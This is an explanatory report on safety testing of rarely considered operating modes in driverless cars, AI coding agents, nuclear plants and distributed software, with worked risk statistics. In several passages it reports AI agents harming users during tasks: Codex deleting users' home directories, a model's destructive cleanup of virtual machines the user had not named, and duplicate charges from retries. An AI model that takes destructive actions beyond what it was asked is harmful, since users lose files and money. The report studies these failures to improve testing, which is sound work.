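# Untested Everyday Operating Modes in AI Safety Evaluation

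## Operating modes and the three claims about neglected ones

An operating mode is a distinct kind of activity that a system carries out, with its own goal and often its own code or instructions. Most AI systems have several. A driverless car drives forward to a destination, but it also reverses, pulls over and waits. An AI agent that writes software also retries failed commands and cleans up after itself. People usually judge such a system by its main task, but its other activities can also do damage. According to the Los Angeles Times in *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023), a driverless Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path in October 2023, stopped, and then dragged the person about 20 feet while pulling over out of traffic. According to an OpenAI engineer's statement reposted by Willison (2026), in July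 2026 the company's coding agent Codex mistakenly deleted some users' home directories, which hold most of a person's files, while trying to work with a temporary directory of its own.

Low-salience modes are operating modes that users and evaluators rarely think of as the system's purpose, such as pulling over after a crash or handling temporary files. They may get less testing than their risk warrants.

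### The systems and their parts

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a driverless car within set conditions. The industry's standard vocabulary, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), applies the term to Levels 3 to 5 of its automation scale, where the system does all the driving.

When an ADS has to abandon a trip, for instance because a sensor has failed, it should reach a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. The SAE wording, which the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats, ties the term to reducing crash risk "when a given trip cannot or should not be completed". A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) interprets the term as covering both where the vehicle stops and what it does while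 stopped. Neither the SAE wording nor the commentary specifies a stopping place. Stopping in a traffic lane and stopping on the shoulder can both qualify, and which is less risky depends on what or who is around the car.

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model that reasons and plans; modules that take in text, images and tool outputs; modules that act on outside tools; and a memory that lasts across interactions. Much of this is in the harness, the software outside the model that runs its tool calls, handles errors and controls what it sees. Harnesses differ in their tool formats, retry logic and standing instructions, so *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*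 (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a single harness for all its experiments.

The study was about context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run exceeds that limit, the harness has a model summarize the work so far, discards the full history and lets the agent continue from the summary.

An agent's actions can also have side effects, which are changes outside the conversation, such as a deleted file or a charged card. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not. If an agent makes a payment that isn't idempotent and the confirmation gets lost, trying again may charge the card twice. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks for comparing systems), tested agents under lost confirmations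 and found severe duplicate side effects.

### Exposure and coverage

Exposure is how often or how long a system is in a given mode, and it is the denominator of any failure rate. Software engineers measured it long before AI agents existed. John Musa, a reliability engineer, called the complete set of a system's functions, each with its probability of occurrence, an "operational profile". In a telephone example from Musa (1999), an answered voice call without a pager has a probability of 0.18, an unanswered one 0.17 and a fax call 0.15.

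A mode can have low salience and high exposure. Hardly anyone would name reversing as their reason for wanting a car, or compaction as their reason for wanting a language model. But many cars reverse for a few seconds on nearly every trip, and when Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the OpenAI models they tested averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

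Coverage is the share of a system's modes, code or situations that a set of tests both exercises and scores. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on personal computers, exercises the handling of tool failures but does not score it. If a run ends without a usable answer because a tool failed or the time ran out, the evaluators run the task again, whereas wrong answers count as failures. This policy is fair if the aim is to measure how well agents answer questions, but it gives an agent that handles a broken tool badly another attempt where it might have got a lower score.

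### Modes and edge cases

The nearest familiar idea is the edge case. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), defines it as a rare situation that will come up only occasionally but still needs specific design attention. The British standards body BSI defines it more narrowly in *Edge case* (2022), as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario". They also differ on the related term "corner case", which Koopman uses for a combination of normal operating parameters and BSI uses for a combination of rare ones. Usage is loose in practice as well. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots amid reflected red lights, and asks whether a robotaxi's designers should count that as an edge case.

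All of these definitions concern unusual circumstances, whereas a mode is an activity. An edge case here means a rare situation within a common mode. It differs from a neglected mode in that only the system's surroundings have changed, not its goal.

When a car driving forward meets a flooded road, the flood is an edge case, because the circumstance is odd but the car is still heading for its destination. If the car then gives up the trip and looks for somewhere to stop, it has entered another mode, and a test of flood detection does not cover what it does next.

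A stopped school bus is harder to classify. It is too common on weekday mornings to be a good example of an edge case, and yielding to it is part of forward driving. Once the car has stopped, however, it is waiting, and its goal is now to stay put until the bus's signals clear. A car that drives past the bus has failed at forward driving, while one that stops but sets off too early has failed at waiting.

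Pulling over in a narrow alley combines an easily overlooked operating mode with an unusual place. Test designers will miss it if they draw all their edge cases from forward driving or test pulling over only on wide streets.

Retrying after a timeout counts as a mode, while the timeout itself is a fairly common circumstance. The retry has its own goal (find out whether the first attempt worked and, if it did not, make the change exactly once) and often its own code in the harness. The edge case within this mode is a first attempt that took effect but whose confirmation was lost. *UndoBench* concentrates its main study on faults at that point.

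The line still depends on how finely an analyst divides a system's activities. An analyst could call "driving through floods" a separate mode and then claim that this mode is neglected and fails often. Fixing the list of modes before looking at the failures prevents this. Some failures still involve two modes, because a car can misread a situation in one mode and cause the injury in the next.

### Three separate claims

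The worry about neglected modes combines three claims: that low-salience modes are (1) undertested, (2) more likely to fail per use, and (3) the source of a substantial share of total harm. Each can be true while the other two are false.

A mode's expected harm is *e* × *p* × *s*, where *e* is its exposure in number of uses, *p* is its probability of failure per use and *s* is the average harm of a failure. Its share of the total is that product divided by the sum of the products for all modes. Claim 2 is about how *p* differs between modes, and Claim 3 depends on the whole product. The amount of testing is not in the formula, but testing can lower *p* if engineers fix the problems it reveals.

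Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet makes a million trips, each with one stretch of forward driving and one reversing maneuver. Forward driving fails 100 times at an average cost of $20,000. Reversing fails 300 times at an average cost of $500, mostly from scraped bumpers. Reversing is then three times as likely to fail per use but accounts for only about 7 percent of the harm, so claim 2 holds and claim 3 probably does not. If three of those 300 failures instead cost $1 million each, the failure rate stays the same but reversing accounts for about 61 percent of the harm, so a few severe events can determine whether claim 3 holds.

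Claim 3 can also hold without claim 2. If a system uses a mode ten times as often as it performs its main task, and the mode fails half as often per use, the mode still produces five times as many failures. Claim 1 alone does not show that a neglected mode matters. For example, a carmaker might never test how the mirrors fold after parking without causing any problems.

Testing a mode does not make it reliable, either. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) built a benchmark for how agents recover from their own errors and ran 12 models through 5,760 continuations of interrupted tasks. The best model completed 16 percent of recoveries unaided, and 27 percent with guidance on the repair. These high failure rates do not establish claim 2, because every trial started from an attempt that had already gone wrong, so the results cannot be fairly compared with success rates on ordinary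 tasks.

The evidence for claim 1 is an inventory that counts the tests that exercise and score each mode. Whether a count is too low depends on the standard. A mode can have few tests relative to how much the system uses it or relative to the harm it does, and the second standard requires an answer to claim 3 first. Public inventories also omit companies' private tests, so a blank entry is weak evidence of neglect. The entries also have to be fine-grained. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an evaluation of whether a model can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes. It also describes "destructive cleanup" by the model, during internal use, on three virtual machines that the user had not named. An inventory with a single row for "data loss" would show the cleanup hazard as covered because of the overwriting test.

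Testing claim 2 requires both the number of failures and the number of times the mode was used (its exposure), and exposure data are usually missing. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 public reports of people using the recovery features of agent software, such as undoing a change or resuming from a saved checkpoint. Only 19 of the reports describe a full recovery, while 54 describe a partial one and 45 a failure. Users whose agents resume smoothly have little reason to write about it. The failure rate may be high, but it can't be calculated from these reports without a count of the unreported successes.

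Evaluating claim 3 requires data on failures, exposure and severity for the main task as well as the neglected modes, because calculating a share requires a total. With exposure data, an analyst can apply a result from one fleet or group of users to another that uses the modes in different proportions.

### Why low-salience modes might go untested

Several explanations for neglect are plausible. They remain hypotheses, and the evidence for them is uneven.

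Benchmarks score end results. If the scorer checks only the finished job, an agent that gets there after a string of clumsy retries receives the same score as one that finishes cleanly. Dokme and colleagues criticize existing recovery benchmarks because they mostly score whether the agent eventually completes the task, and so cannot show whether it undid its own silent error or told the user. Salle and colleagues describe a related effect when a conversation is compacted into a summary. Benchmark tasks have a fixed objective and leave the agent's progress in files on disk, so the agent can reread most of what the summary drops. But a user's instruction about what to leave alone often exists only in the conversation.

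The survey by Li and colleagues complicates this explanation, because only 10 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks it catalogs judge the outcome of the whole task. Another 16 check for a particular prohibited action, 11 look for patterns across scenarios, and 3 probe underlying dispositions. The explanation is stronger for benchmarks that measure only capability, which the survey leaves out. Benchmarks that check individual actions can also miss low-salience modes. For example, one checks whether the agent called an attacker's tool, which doesn't show how the agent retries or cleans up.

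Demonstrations may also play a part. A company demonstrating a driverless car shows it driving somewhere, and a demonstration of a coding agent ends when the program runs. If test designers base their idea of the product on these demonstrations, their tests will have the same gaps. This is mostly conjecture, and checking it would require records of how designers chose their tasks.

Rare modes yield little data. After the October 2023 crash, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) stated that reviewing how often the fault could recur took about three weeks, partly because the circumstances were so rare. The resulting estimate of one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles spans a factor of ten. A sensible policy can also lead to the neglect of rare modes. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed allocating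 development resources to functions based on use, which gives a seldom-used function few tests however much harm its failures do. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) requires any such description of use to include "the infrequent and exceptional as well as the common and typical".

Split responsibility is a further candidate for agents. One company may train the model while another writes the harness, and retrying, compaction and cleanup depend on both. Even inside a single company, the causes are hard to separate. When users complained in 2025 that Codex was getting worse, OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) found no single large fault. It attributed the complaints to a mixture of smaller problems and shifts in behavior, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction. Slashdot reported that OpenAI's remedies for the 2026 file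 deletions likewise covered the model's instructions, the permission settings and safeguards in the harness. Some evaluators do test the combination. *ShellBench* (2026) compares safety outcomes for each model and harness on the same everyday tasks.

These explanations predict different patterns of neglect. If scarce data were the main cause, frequent modes such as waiting and compaction would be well tested, and only rare ones would have too few tests. If end-result scoring were the main cause, even frequent modes would have too few tests when their failures didn't affect the final result. Split responsibility predicts gaps around the harness, but it applies much less to a driverless-car company that builds its own driving software and runs its own fleet.

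## How test results limit the risk in each mode

Tests can put an upper limit on a mode's likely failure rate even if they find no failures. The limit is lower when more of the tests used that mode. A high limit matters more when people use the mode often or when a failure would do more harm.

To compare modes, it is easier to work out expected harm per run and to replace the exposure count with an exposure share, *w*, which is the fraction of all runs that use the mode. If *p* is again the probability of failure per use and *c* is the average cost of a failure, the expected harm per run is

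*H* = *w*₁*p*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂*c*₂ + …

with one term for each mode. Usage logs give *w*, and past damage gives at least a rough idea of *c*. Estimating *p* is harder, because a mode that fails once in 10,000 uses will usually get through a few hundred tests without failing at all.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes *n* test runs in some mode without a failure. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any *p* that makes this chance less than 5 percent. The upper limit on *p* is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

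For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley and restrict it to samples of more than 30. The limit is 1 percent after 300 clean runs. After 10, the rule gives 30 percent, compared with 25.9 percent from the exact formula.

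The 95 percent confidence means that a tester who uses this method repeatedly will set the limit too low at most one time in 20. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95 percent chance of being below its limit. Calculating that chance would require some view of *p* from before the tests.

The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use and that the scoring catches every failure. A thousand repeats of one cleanup task on the same files put an upper limit on the estimated risk of that task on those files, but provide little evidence about other files. If developers change the model or the harness, the old runs are only indirect evidence about the new version.

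### An example with three modes

A tester samples 10,000 runs of a coding agent in proportion to real use and assigns each run to one mode. The sample contains 9,800 runs of the main task, 190 retries and 10 cleanups, and none fails.

| Mode | Share of use (*w*) | Test runs | Upper limit on *p* | *w* × *p*, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | 98% | 9,800 | 0.031% | 0.030% |
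| Retry | 1.9% | 190 | 1.6% | 0.030% |
| Cleanup | 0.1% | 10 | 25.9% | 0.026% |

These tests can't rule out that cleanup fails about 850 times as often per use as the main task. Yet the last column is nearly the same for all three modes. When test runs are divided in proportion to use, a mode with share *w* gets *wN* of the *N* runs, so its limit on *p* is about 3/(*wN*). Multiplying that limit by *w* cancels the share and leaves 3/*N* for every mode. Cleanup's value is slightly lower only because the approximation is inaccurate for 10 runs.

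Suppose that a failed main task or retry costs $100, while a failed cleanup, which might delete a user's files, costs $10,000. Over 10,000 runs in real use, the limits allow up to about $300 of harm from the main task, $300 from retries and $25,900 from cleanup. Cleanup, which was tested only ten times, accounts for about 98 percent of the possible harm.

The tester then runs cleanup 1,000 more times. With 1,010 runs and still no failures, the limit on cleanup's failure probability falls to 0.3 percent, and its possible harm falls to about $300, similar to the other two modes. Its weight in the formula stays at 0.1 percent because extra tests don't change how people use the product. If the tester had instead drawn the 1,000 extra runs in proportion to use, only one would have been a cleanup, and the limit would have moved from 25.9 to 23.8 percent. Getting 1,010 cleanup runs that way would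 take about a million runs in total.

The targeted tests are just as useful if they find failures. Twenty failures in 1,000 runs would suggest a failure rate of about 2 percent, or $2,000 of harm per 10,000 real runs, and the developers would have those failures to fix.

The $25,900 is a ceiling and a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95 percent limits, which analysts choose out of caution, can backfire when used in later decisions. A team that treats every ceiling as an expected loss will put its effort wherever it knows least, even if it has good reason to think the risk there is small. The paper recommends starting from a prior, a probability distribution for *p* that expresses what the team already knows, and updating it with the test results.

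The choice of prior makes a large difference when there are only ten tests. If every value of *p* was equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after ten cleanups without a failure is 8.3 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives 4.5 percent. A team that has seen one failure in about 1,000 runs of similar commands would estimate about 0.1 percent, and the ten tests would hardly change that. In the example, these estimates correspond to about $8,300, $4,500 and $100 of harm. The lowest estimate is the best one if the earlier commands really were similar, but otherwise it is badly misleading.

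Adding the ceilings together also exaggerates the overall risk, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out about combining results from the rule of three. The last column of the table adds up to 0.086 percent, but the 10,000 clean runs taken together limit the overall failure probability to 0.03 percent. For the overall probability to be 0.086 percent, all three modes would have to be at their ceilings at once, and the chance of a completely clean record would then be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000.

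### The case for testing by use

That pooled figure of 0.03 percent supports a good argument against special tests for rare modes. If tests are a random sample of real use, each test has the same chance of failing as a real run. After *N* tests without a failure, the overall failure probability is below about 3/*N*, however the failures are divided between modes. If all failures are equally harmful, this also limits the total harm.

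The argument works without a list of modes, because a sample of recorded use will include activities that no test designer thought of, in proportion to how often they occur. An activity too rare to appear in the sample can't cause many failures. A mode that makes up 0.1 percent of use adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, even if it fails every time.

Under these conditions, the 1,000 extra cleanup tests are nearly wasted. The limit on total failures stays at 0.03 percent because the main task alone could still account for that much. If the tester had spread the extra tests in proportion to use, the limit would have fallen to 0.027 percent.

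This is the reasoning behind Musa's operational profiles. Musa added the practical argument that schedules often cut testing short, and if the tests follow the profile, the functions people use most will have had the most testing when that happens.

Musa also distinguished failures by severity. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a tutorial on Musa's method, Williams (2014) teaches testers to distribute test cases and test time according to both the operational profile and how critical each operation is. Natarajan (2004), in *Reliability Engineering*, reproduces Musa's table of target failure rates, which are based on cost. A failure that costs $1,000 may happen once per 1,000 hours. One that kills one or two people, or costs around $1 million, may happen once per million hours, and one that kills hundreds, or costs over $1 billion, may happen once per billion hours. In each case,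 the cost times the permitted rate is about $1 per hour, so the targets equalize expected harm.

Those targets are hard to confirm by testing. The rule of three also applies to hours, so showing that a dangerous operation fails less than once per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours, or about 340 years on one machine.

Both sides accept that a rare operation deserves extra tests when its failures do far more harm than others. They disagree about how often that is true and whether test suites match real use. A handwritten benchmark, with tasks chosen because they are interesting or easy to score, is not a sample of real use, so a clean record on it doesn't support the argument.

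How often the agent uses a mode can also change after testing. Suppose a new feature makes the agent clean up in one run out of ten instead of one in a thousand. If cleanup had only ten tests, all free of failures, it could now cause failures in up to 2.6 percent of all runs. With 1,010 failure-free tests, the limit would be 0.03 percent.

### How to divide a test budget

A tester who wants the most precise estimate of total harm can calculate how many runs each mode should get. The estimate is the harm formula with each *p* replaced by the observed fraction of failures. If each mode has a fixed cost per failure, the variance of the estimate, a measure of its random error, is the sum over modes of

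*w*²*c*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

One more run in a mode reduces the variance by about *w*²*c*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*². For a fixed total number of runs, the best division makes this reduction the same in every mode, since otherwise the tester could gain by moving a run from one mode to another. Taking the square root gives

*n* proportional to *w* · *c* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. It assumes that a test takes the same effort to run in every mode. If failures are also equally likely and equally harmful in every mode, it reduces to Musa's basic method, which tests each mode in proportion to its use.

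The formula requires *p*, which the tests are supposed to measure, so the tester has to guess it from a small pilot study, similar systems or judgment. The guess affects how the runs should be divided. In the example, if all three modes are equally likely to fail, cleanup should get about 9 percent of the runs because its failures are so serious. If the tester instead guesses that the main task fails once in 10,000 uses, retries once in 1,000 and cleanup once in 100, the best division of 10,000 runs is about 4,800 for the main task, 300 for retries and 4,900 for cleanup. With the same guesses but equally serious failures in all three modes, cleanup would still get about 95 runs, compared with 10 if the runs were divided by use.

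Using the observed failure rate as the guess can go badly wrong. If cleanup has no failures in ten runs, its observed rate is zero, and the formula assigns it no further tests. A poor guess does less harm if every mode still gets some tests. The estimate is then less precise but not biased, because the tester still weights each mode by its real share of use.

A tester who expects no failures and wants the lowest possible ceiling on harm can use a simpler rule and divide the runs among the modes in proportion to *wc*. If a mode has no failures in *n* runs, its ceiling is about 3*wc*/*n*, so this split makes the ceilings equal. For 11,000 runs, it gives about 9,810 main tasks, 190 retries and 1,000 cleanups, almost exactly what the tester had after the extra cleanup runs.

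### Why a list of failures is not enough

A list of incidents cannot by itself establish claim 2, that low-salience modes are more likely to fail per use.

Comparing failure rates between modes requires knowing how often each mode runs, as well as how often it failed. Suppose a list contains 40 failures of the main task and 10 of cleanup. If the main task makes up 98 percent of runs and cleanup 0.1 percent, cleanup fails about 245 times as often per use. If the agent instead cleans up after every main task, the same list means that cleanup fails only a quarter as often. The list may also undercount minor failures, since people are more likely to report a deleted directory than a clumsy retry that eventually worked.

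The other reason is that testing removes more bugs from the modes that get more tests. Suppose the main task and cleanup both start with 20 bugs, and each bug causes a failure in one out of every 1,000 uses of its mode. Both modes then fail about 2 percent of the time. The developers run 9,800 tests of the main task and 10 of cleanup, and they fix every bug that causes a failure. They will almost certainly find all 20 bugs in the main task and most likely find none in cleanup.

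At that point the developers' records contain 20 bugs in the main task and none in cleanup, which might suggest that cleanup is more reliable. After release, nearly all the incident reports will be about cleanup, because the remaining bugs are there. Claim 2 is now true of the product, since cleanup fails 2 percent of the time and the main task hardly ever does. The developers wrote both modes equally badly but tested only the main task, so it would be wrong to conclude from the incident reports that cleanup code is naturally harder to write.

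More cleanup tests should remove the difference if leftover faults explain it, but the difference will persist even with equal testing if cleanup is inherently harder, for instance because it starts from a messier state. Telling these explanations apart requires failure rates measured at comparable levels of testing, which are scarce even for error-handling code in ordinary software.

### Risk at nuclear plants during shutdown

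Nuclear engineers do know how long their reactors spend in modes that get little attention, because operators plan and record the time in each state. One such mode is shutdown, which is easy to overlook because people judge a power plant by the electricity it produces. A reactor spends weeks shut down for refueling and repairs, and its fuel still needs cooling during that time because radioactive decay continues to produce heat.

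*Evaluation of Potential Severe Accidents During Low Power and Shutdown Operations* (Brown, Kmetyk et al., 1995) reports that analysts had assumed most of the risk came from running at full power, because decay heat declines after shutdown and operators then have more time to deal with a problem. However, plant rules allow more safety equipment to be out of service during shutdown, which weakens this reasoning.

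In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began studying two plants, Surry in Virginia and Grand Gulf in Mississippi. For each plant, analysts divided the time away from full power into operating states, such as cooling down, draining and refueling. They roughly screened all the states, then analyzed a few in detail. The detailed method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts from a possible trigger, such as a loss of power, and follows a branch for each way in which pumps, valves and operators might succeed or fail. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of the branches that end in damaged fuel. Analysts then estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

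At Surry, the detailed analysis covered mid-loop operation, in which operators lower the cooling water to about the middle of the pipes that connect to the reactor vessel. Chu and Pratt summarize the results in *Risk Contribution from Low Power and Shutdown of a Pressurized Water Reactor*. At Grand Gulf, Brown and colleagues studied a state roughly corresponding to cold shutdown during a refueling outage. The figures below cover accidents that begin with equipment failures or operator errors, and exclude fires, floods and earthquakes.

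| Plant and mode | Share of the year | Core damage per million calendar years | Core damage per billion hours in the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, mid-loop | 6.6% | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Surry, full power | most of the year | 40 | 4.6 |
| Grand Gulf, cold shutdown | about 3% | 2.1 | about 8 |
| Grand Gulf, full power | most of the year | 4.1 | 0.47 |

Both shutdown modes carry less risk of core damage per year than full power. Per hour, however, mid-loop operation at Surry is 1.9 times as dangerous as full power, and cold shutdown at Grand Gulf is roughly 17 times as dangerous. The hourly risk at full power is the annual risk divided by all the hours in a year, so if the annual risk already allows for time offline, the true ratios are a little lower.

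Claim 2 therefore holds for both modes, at least in these models. Claim 3, that neglected modes cause a substantial share of total harm, also depends on severity. In the most likely Grand Gulf shutdown accidents, the containment building, which is meant to contain any radioactive release, is open. Brown and colleagues estimated the average total radiation dose to people within 50 miles at 0.99 person-rem per year from cold shutdown and 0.52 from full power. (A person-rem is a unit of radiation dose added up over a population.) The plant spends only about 3 percent as much time in cold shutdown as at full power, but cold shutdown has 17 times the hourly accident rate and 3.7 times the dose per accident. Multiplying these three factors gives about 1.9 times the harm of full power. The estimated number of eventual cancer deaths is four times as high, but part of that difference comes from a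 newer model of how radiation causes cancer.

In the Surry results, the estimated radiation dose to the population is about as high for mid-loop operation as for full power, again because the containment would often be open. But early deaths from radiation are more than 100 times less likely during mid-loop operation, because the short-lived substances that cause most of them have largely decayed by then.

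The risk during shutdown also varies by cause and over time, and a single failure rate would hide this. Chu and Pratt found that fires during mid-loop operation cause about as much core damage per year as fires at full power, even though plants spend much less time in mid-loop operation. Cables for most of the equipment that operators would need run close together in a few places, where a single fire could destroy them all. Earthquakes cause at least 300 times as much core damage per year at full power as during shutdown. In the first few days after shutdown, the hourly rate of core damage from equipment failures and operator errors during mid-loop operation is about nine times the full-power rate. After a month, it is less than half the full-power rate.

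Chu and Pratt found that operators had few written procedures for accidents during shutdown, and that operator errors were the main cause of core damage in the model.

These numbers have serious limits. The exposure is real, but the failure rates come from models because core damage accidents are far too rare to count. Chu and Pratt acknowledge very large uncertainty in the probabilities of human error. At Grand Gulf, the 90 percent range for core damage per million years is 0.4 to 5.6 for cold shutdown, which lies entirely within the range of 0.2 to 14 for full power. Each study covers one plant, and the teams chose the states for detailed study partly because screening had pointed to them. Brown and colleagues also note that rescheduling maintenance to make one state safer can move the risk into another.

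A more recent NRC study, *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues, 2025), covers a wider range of shutdown states. It estimated 13 core damage accidents per million years across all of a reference plant's shutdown states, as the plant stood in 2012. Backup equipment that the industry introduced later, mainly for losses of electrical power, lowers the estimate to 6.3. Mid-loop operation accounts for only about a fifth of the 2012 figure. The largest share, around 45 percent, comes from two states in which deep water covers the fuel and accidents would develop slowly. These states last a long time, and much of the safety equipment is out of service for maintenance during them.

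Wood and colleagues also report that in 2012 the plant's severe accident guidelines included an instruction not to use them for accidents that began during shutdown. Later versions apply to every mode. NRC policy has been less strict about risk analysis. An NRC staff paper (2000) quotes guidance that risk assessments must address all operating modes, but that a qualitative treatment may often be enough for modes that analysts have not modeled.

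The 2025 study calculated the risk from fires and earthquakes at full power but still not during shutdown, even though the Surry team had found that fires during shutdown conditions that make up 7 percent of the year could cause about as much core damage as fires at full power.

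## Field studies of failures in rarely run software

Unlike nuclear plant operators, software developers seldom record how often each part of a system runs, so researchers who study rarely run code mostly work backward from failures to their causes. They have concentrated on code for error handling, retries and crash recovery, which driverless cars and agent harnesses also need.

### Rare conditions in Space Shuttle software

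Herbert Hecht and Patrick Crane's *Rare Conditions and their Effect on Software Failures* (1994) studies failures in the Space Shuttle's avionics software. Hecht, Hecht and Wallace summarize the results in *Toward More Effective Testing for High Assurance Systems*. The project graded failures from 1 to 5 by their consequences. Category 1 failures endangered safety, category 2 failures endangered the mission, and categories 3 to 5 were progressively less serious. Rare events caused all the identifiable failures in category 1. They were much less important in category 3 and were not the main cause in categories 4 and 5.

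The serious failures typically required two rare events at once. Reports that listed any rare event as a cause listed 1.95 on average. Testers are unlikely to encounter such combinations by chance. If two independent conditions each occur in one run in 1,000, both occur in one run in a million, so a tester who samples from real use would need about a million runs to see the combination once.

These failures appeared in final testing, after earlier tests had removed many of the more common faults, so rare events are prominent partly because of selection. Hecht and colleagues suggest that the categories differ because developers may do less testing on program segments that can't cause a critical failure, leaving faults that ordinary conditions can still trigger in final testing. In that case, rare events would dominate the serious failures even if they were no more likely than other events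 to cause serious harm.

### Mishandled errors in distributed systems

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied user-reported failures in five distributed systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. A distributed system spreads data and work over many machines, called nodes, and should keep running when some fail.

The researchers took tickets from the projects' public bug trackers, keeping those from 2010 or later that developers had marked as severe. They excluded tickets reported by the same developer who was assigned to fix them, since these probably came from testing. They then randomly selected 198 of the remaining tickets, about 40 for each system. Two people examined each failure separately before agreeing on a classification, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures.

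Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 44 of these (92 percent), the software detected and signaled an error that need not have been fatal, but then handled it incorrectly. Only 25 percent of the other 150 failures involved mishandled errors.

| What was wrong | Share of catastrophic failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | HBase deleted the record of an old data region, failed to create its replacements and merely logged the failure, so the data was lost |
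| The handler shut the system down for too wide a class of errors | 8% | A glitch in the HDFS master node brought down every data node |
| The handler was unfinished and contained a "TODO" note | 2% | A rare restart left jobs hanging on a MapReduce cluster of 4,000 nodes |
| Another fault that any test of the handler would have exposed | 23% | A rare error made HBase abort the whole cluster |
| A complex fault in the handling logic | 34% | One HDFS client with faulty memory reported good data as corrupt, and the system marked it as unrecoverable |
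| Something other than error handling | 8% | Servers mistakenly sent errors that shut down all their clients |

The first four rows add up to the 58 percent of catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues say simple tests of the error handlers could have caught. A reviewer could have spotted the mistakes in the top three rows, 35 percent in all, without running a test or understanding the system. Any test that ran the faulty statements would have exposed the 23 percent in the fourth row. This supports claim 1, that low-salience modes are undertested, because these were mature, widely used products whose developers already ran unit tests, injected random errors and used bug-finding tools.

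Mishandled errors contributed to about 82 of the 198 failures, and 44 of those (54 percent) were catastrophic. Of the roughly 116 failures without a mishandled error, 4 (about 3 percent) were catastrophic. Error-handling faults therefore account for nearly all of the catastrophic failures in this sample. This favors claim 3, about the share of total harm, although the study doesn't estimate how much harm each failure caused.

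The 92 percent has a less alarming reading. These systems are designed to survive the loss of a node, so an outage for everyone almost requires the recovery code to fail as well. Nobody files a ticket when the software handles an error correctly, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit these many errors. The sample is also small, with 48 catastrophic failures, of which 21 came from HBase and only 2 from Cassandra. Sampling error alone gives the 92 percent a range of roughly 80 to 97. An older study that they cite, of IBM's MVS operating system between 1986 and 1989, attributed 21 percent of all failures and 36 percent of high-impact ones to incorrect error recovery. Error recovery was again to blame for a larger share of severe failures than of all failures, but the gap was much smaller.

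To find out how common the simplest mistakes were, the team wrote Aspirator, a tool that scans a program for the patterns in the table's first three rows. In nine systems with 36,745 error handlers, it found 121 bugs and 379 doubtful practices, and raised 115 false alarms. The bugs amount to about one per 300 handlers, but there is no matching figure for ordinary code. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 problems the team reported.

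The researchers set Aspirator, a tool for finding neglected code, to ignore certain errors that arise while a program is shutting down, closing or cleaning up, reasoning that such errors probably matter less when the system is stopping anyway. The setting reduced false alarms and didn't hide any of the simple mistakes behind the catastrophic failures in their sample, but it made Aspirator skip much of the code for stopping and cleaning up.

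### Retrying and recovering after a crash

In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) searched the bug trackers of eight Java applications for words such as "retry" and "resubmit" and analyzed 70 confirmed bugs reported between 2018 and 2023. The bugs divide almost evenly into three groups.

In 25 of the cases, the software made the wrong decision about whether to retry, such as giving up after a temporary error or repeating an operation that could never succeed. The database program Hive, for example, could treat a user's cancellation of a task as a failure and put the task back in the queue. Another 23 cases concerned when to retry. Ten of these had no pause between attempts, which can flood a server with requests, and 13 involved faulty limits on the number of attempts. HDFS, for instance, stopped retrying only when the number of attempts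 equaled the configured maximum, so it never stopped if the maximum was negative.

The remaining 22 of the 70 bugs were in how the software retried. For example, when HBase empties a table, one step writes a set of new files. If that step failed partway, HBase retried it without removing the files it had already written, and those files made every later attempt fail. Developers gave 80 percent of all 70 bugs a priority of "major" or higher.

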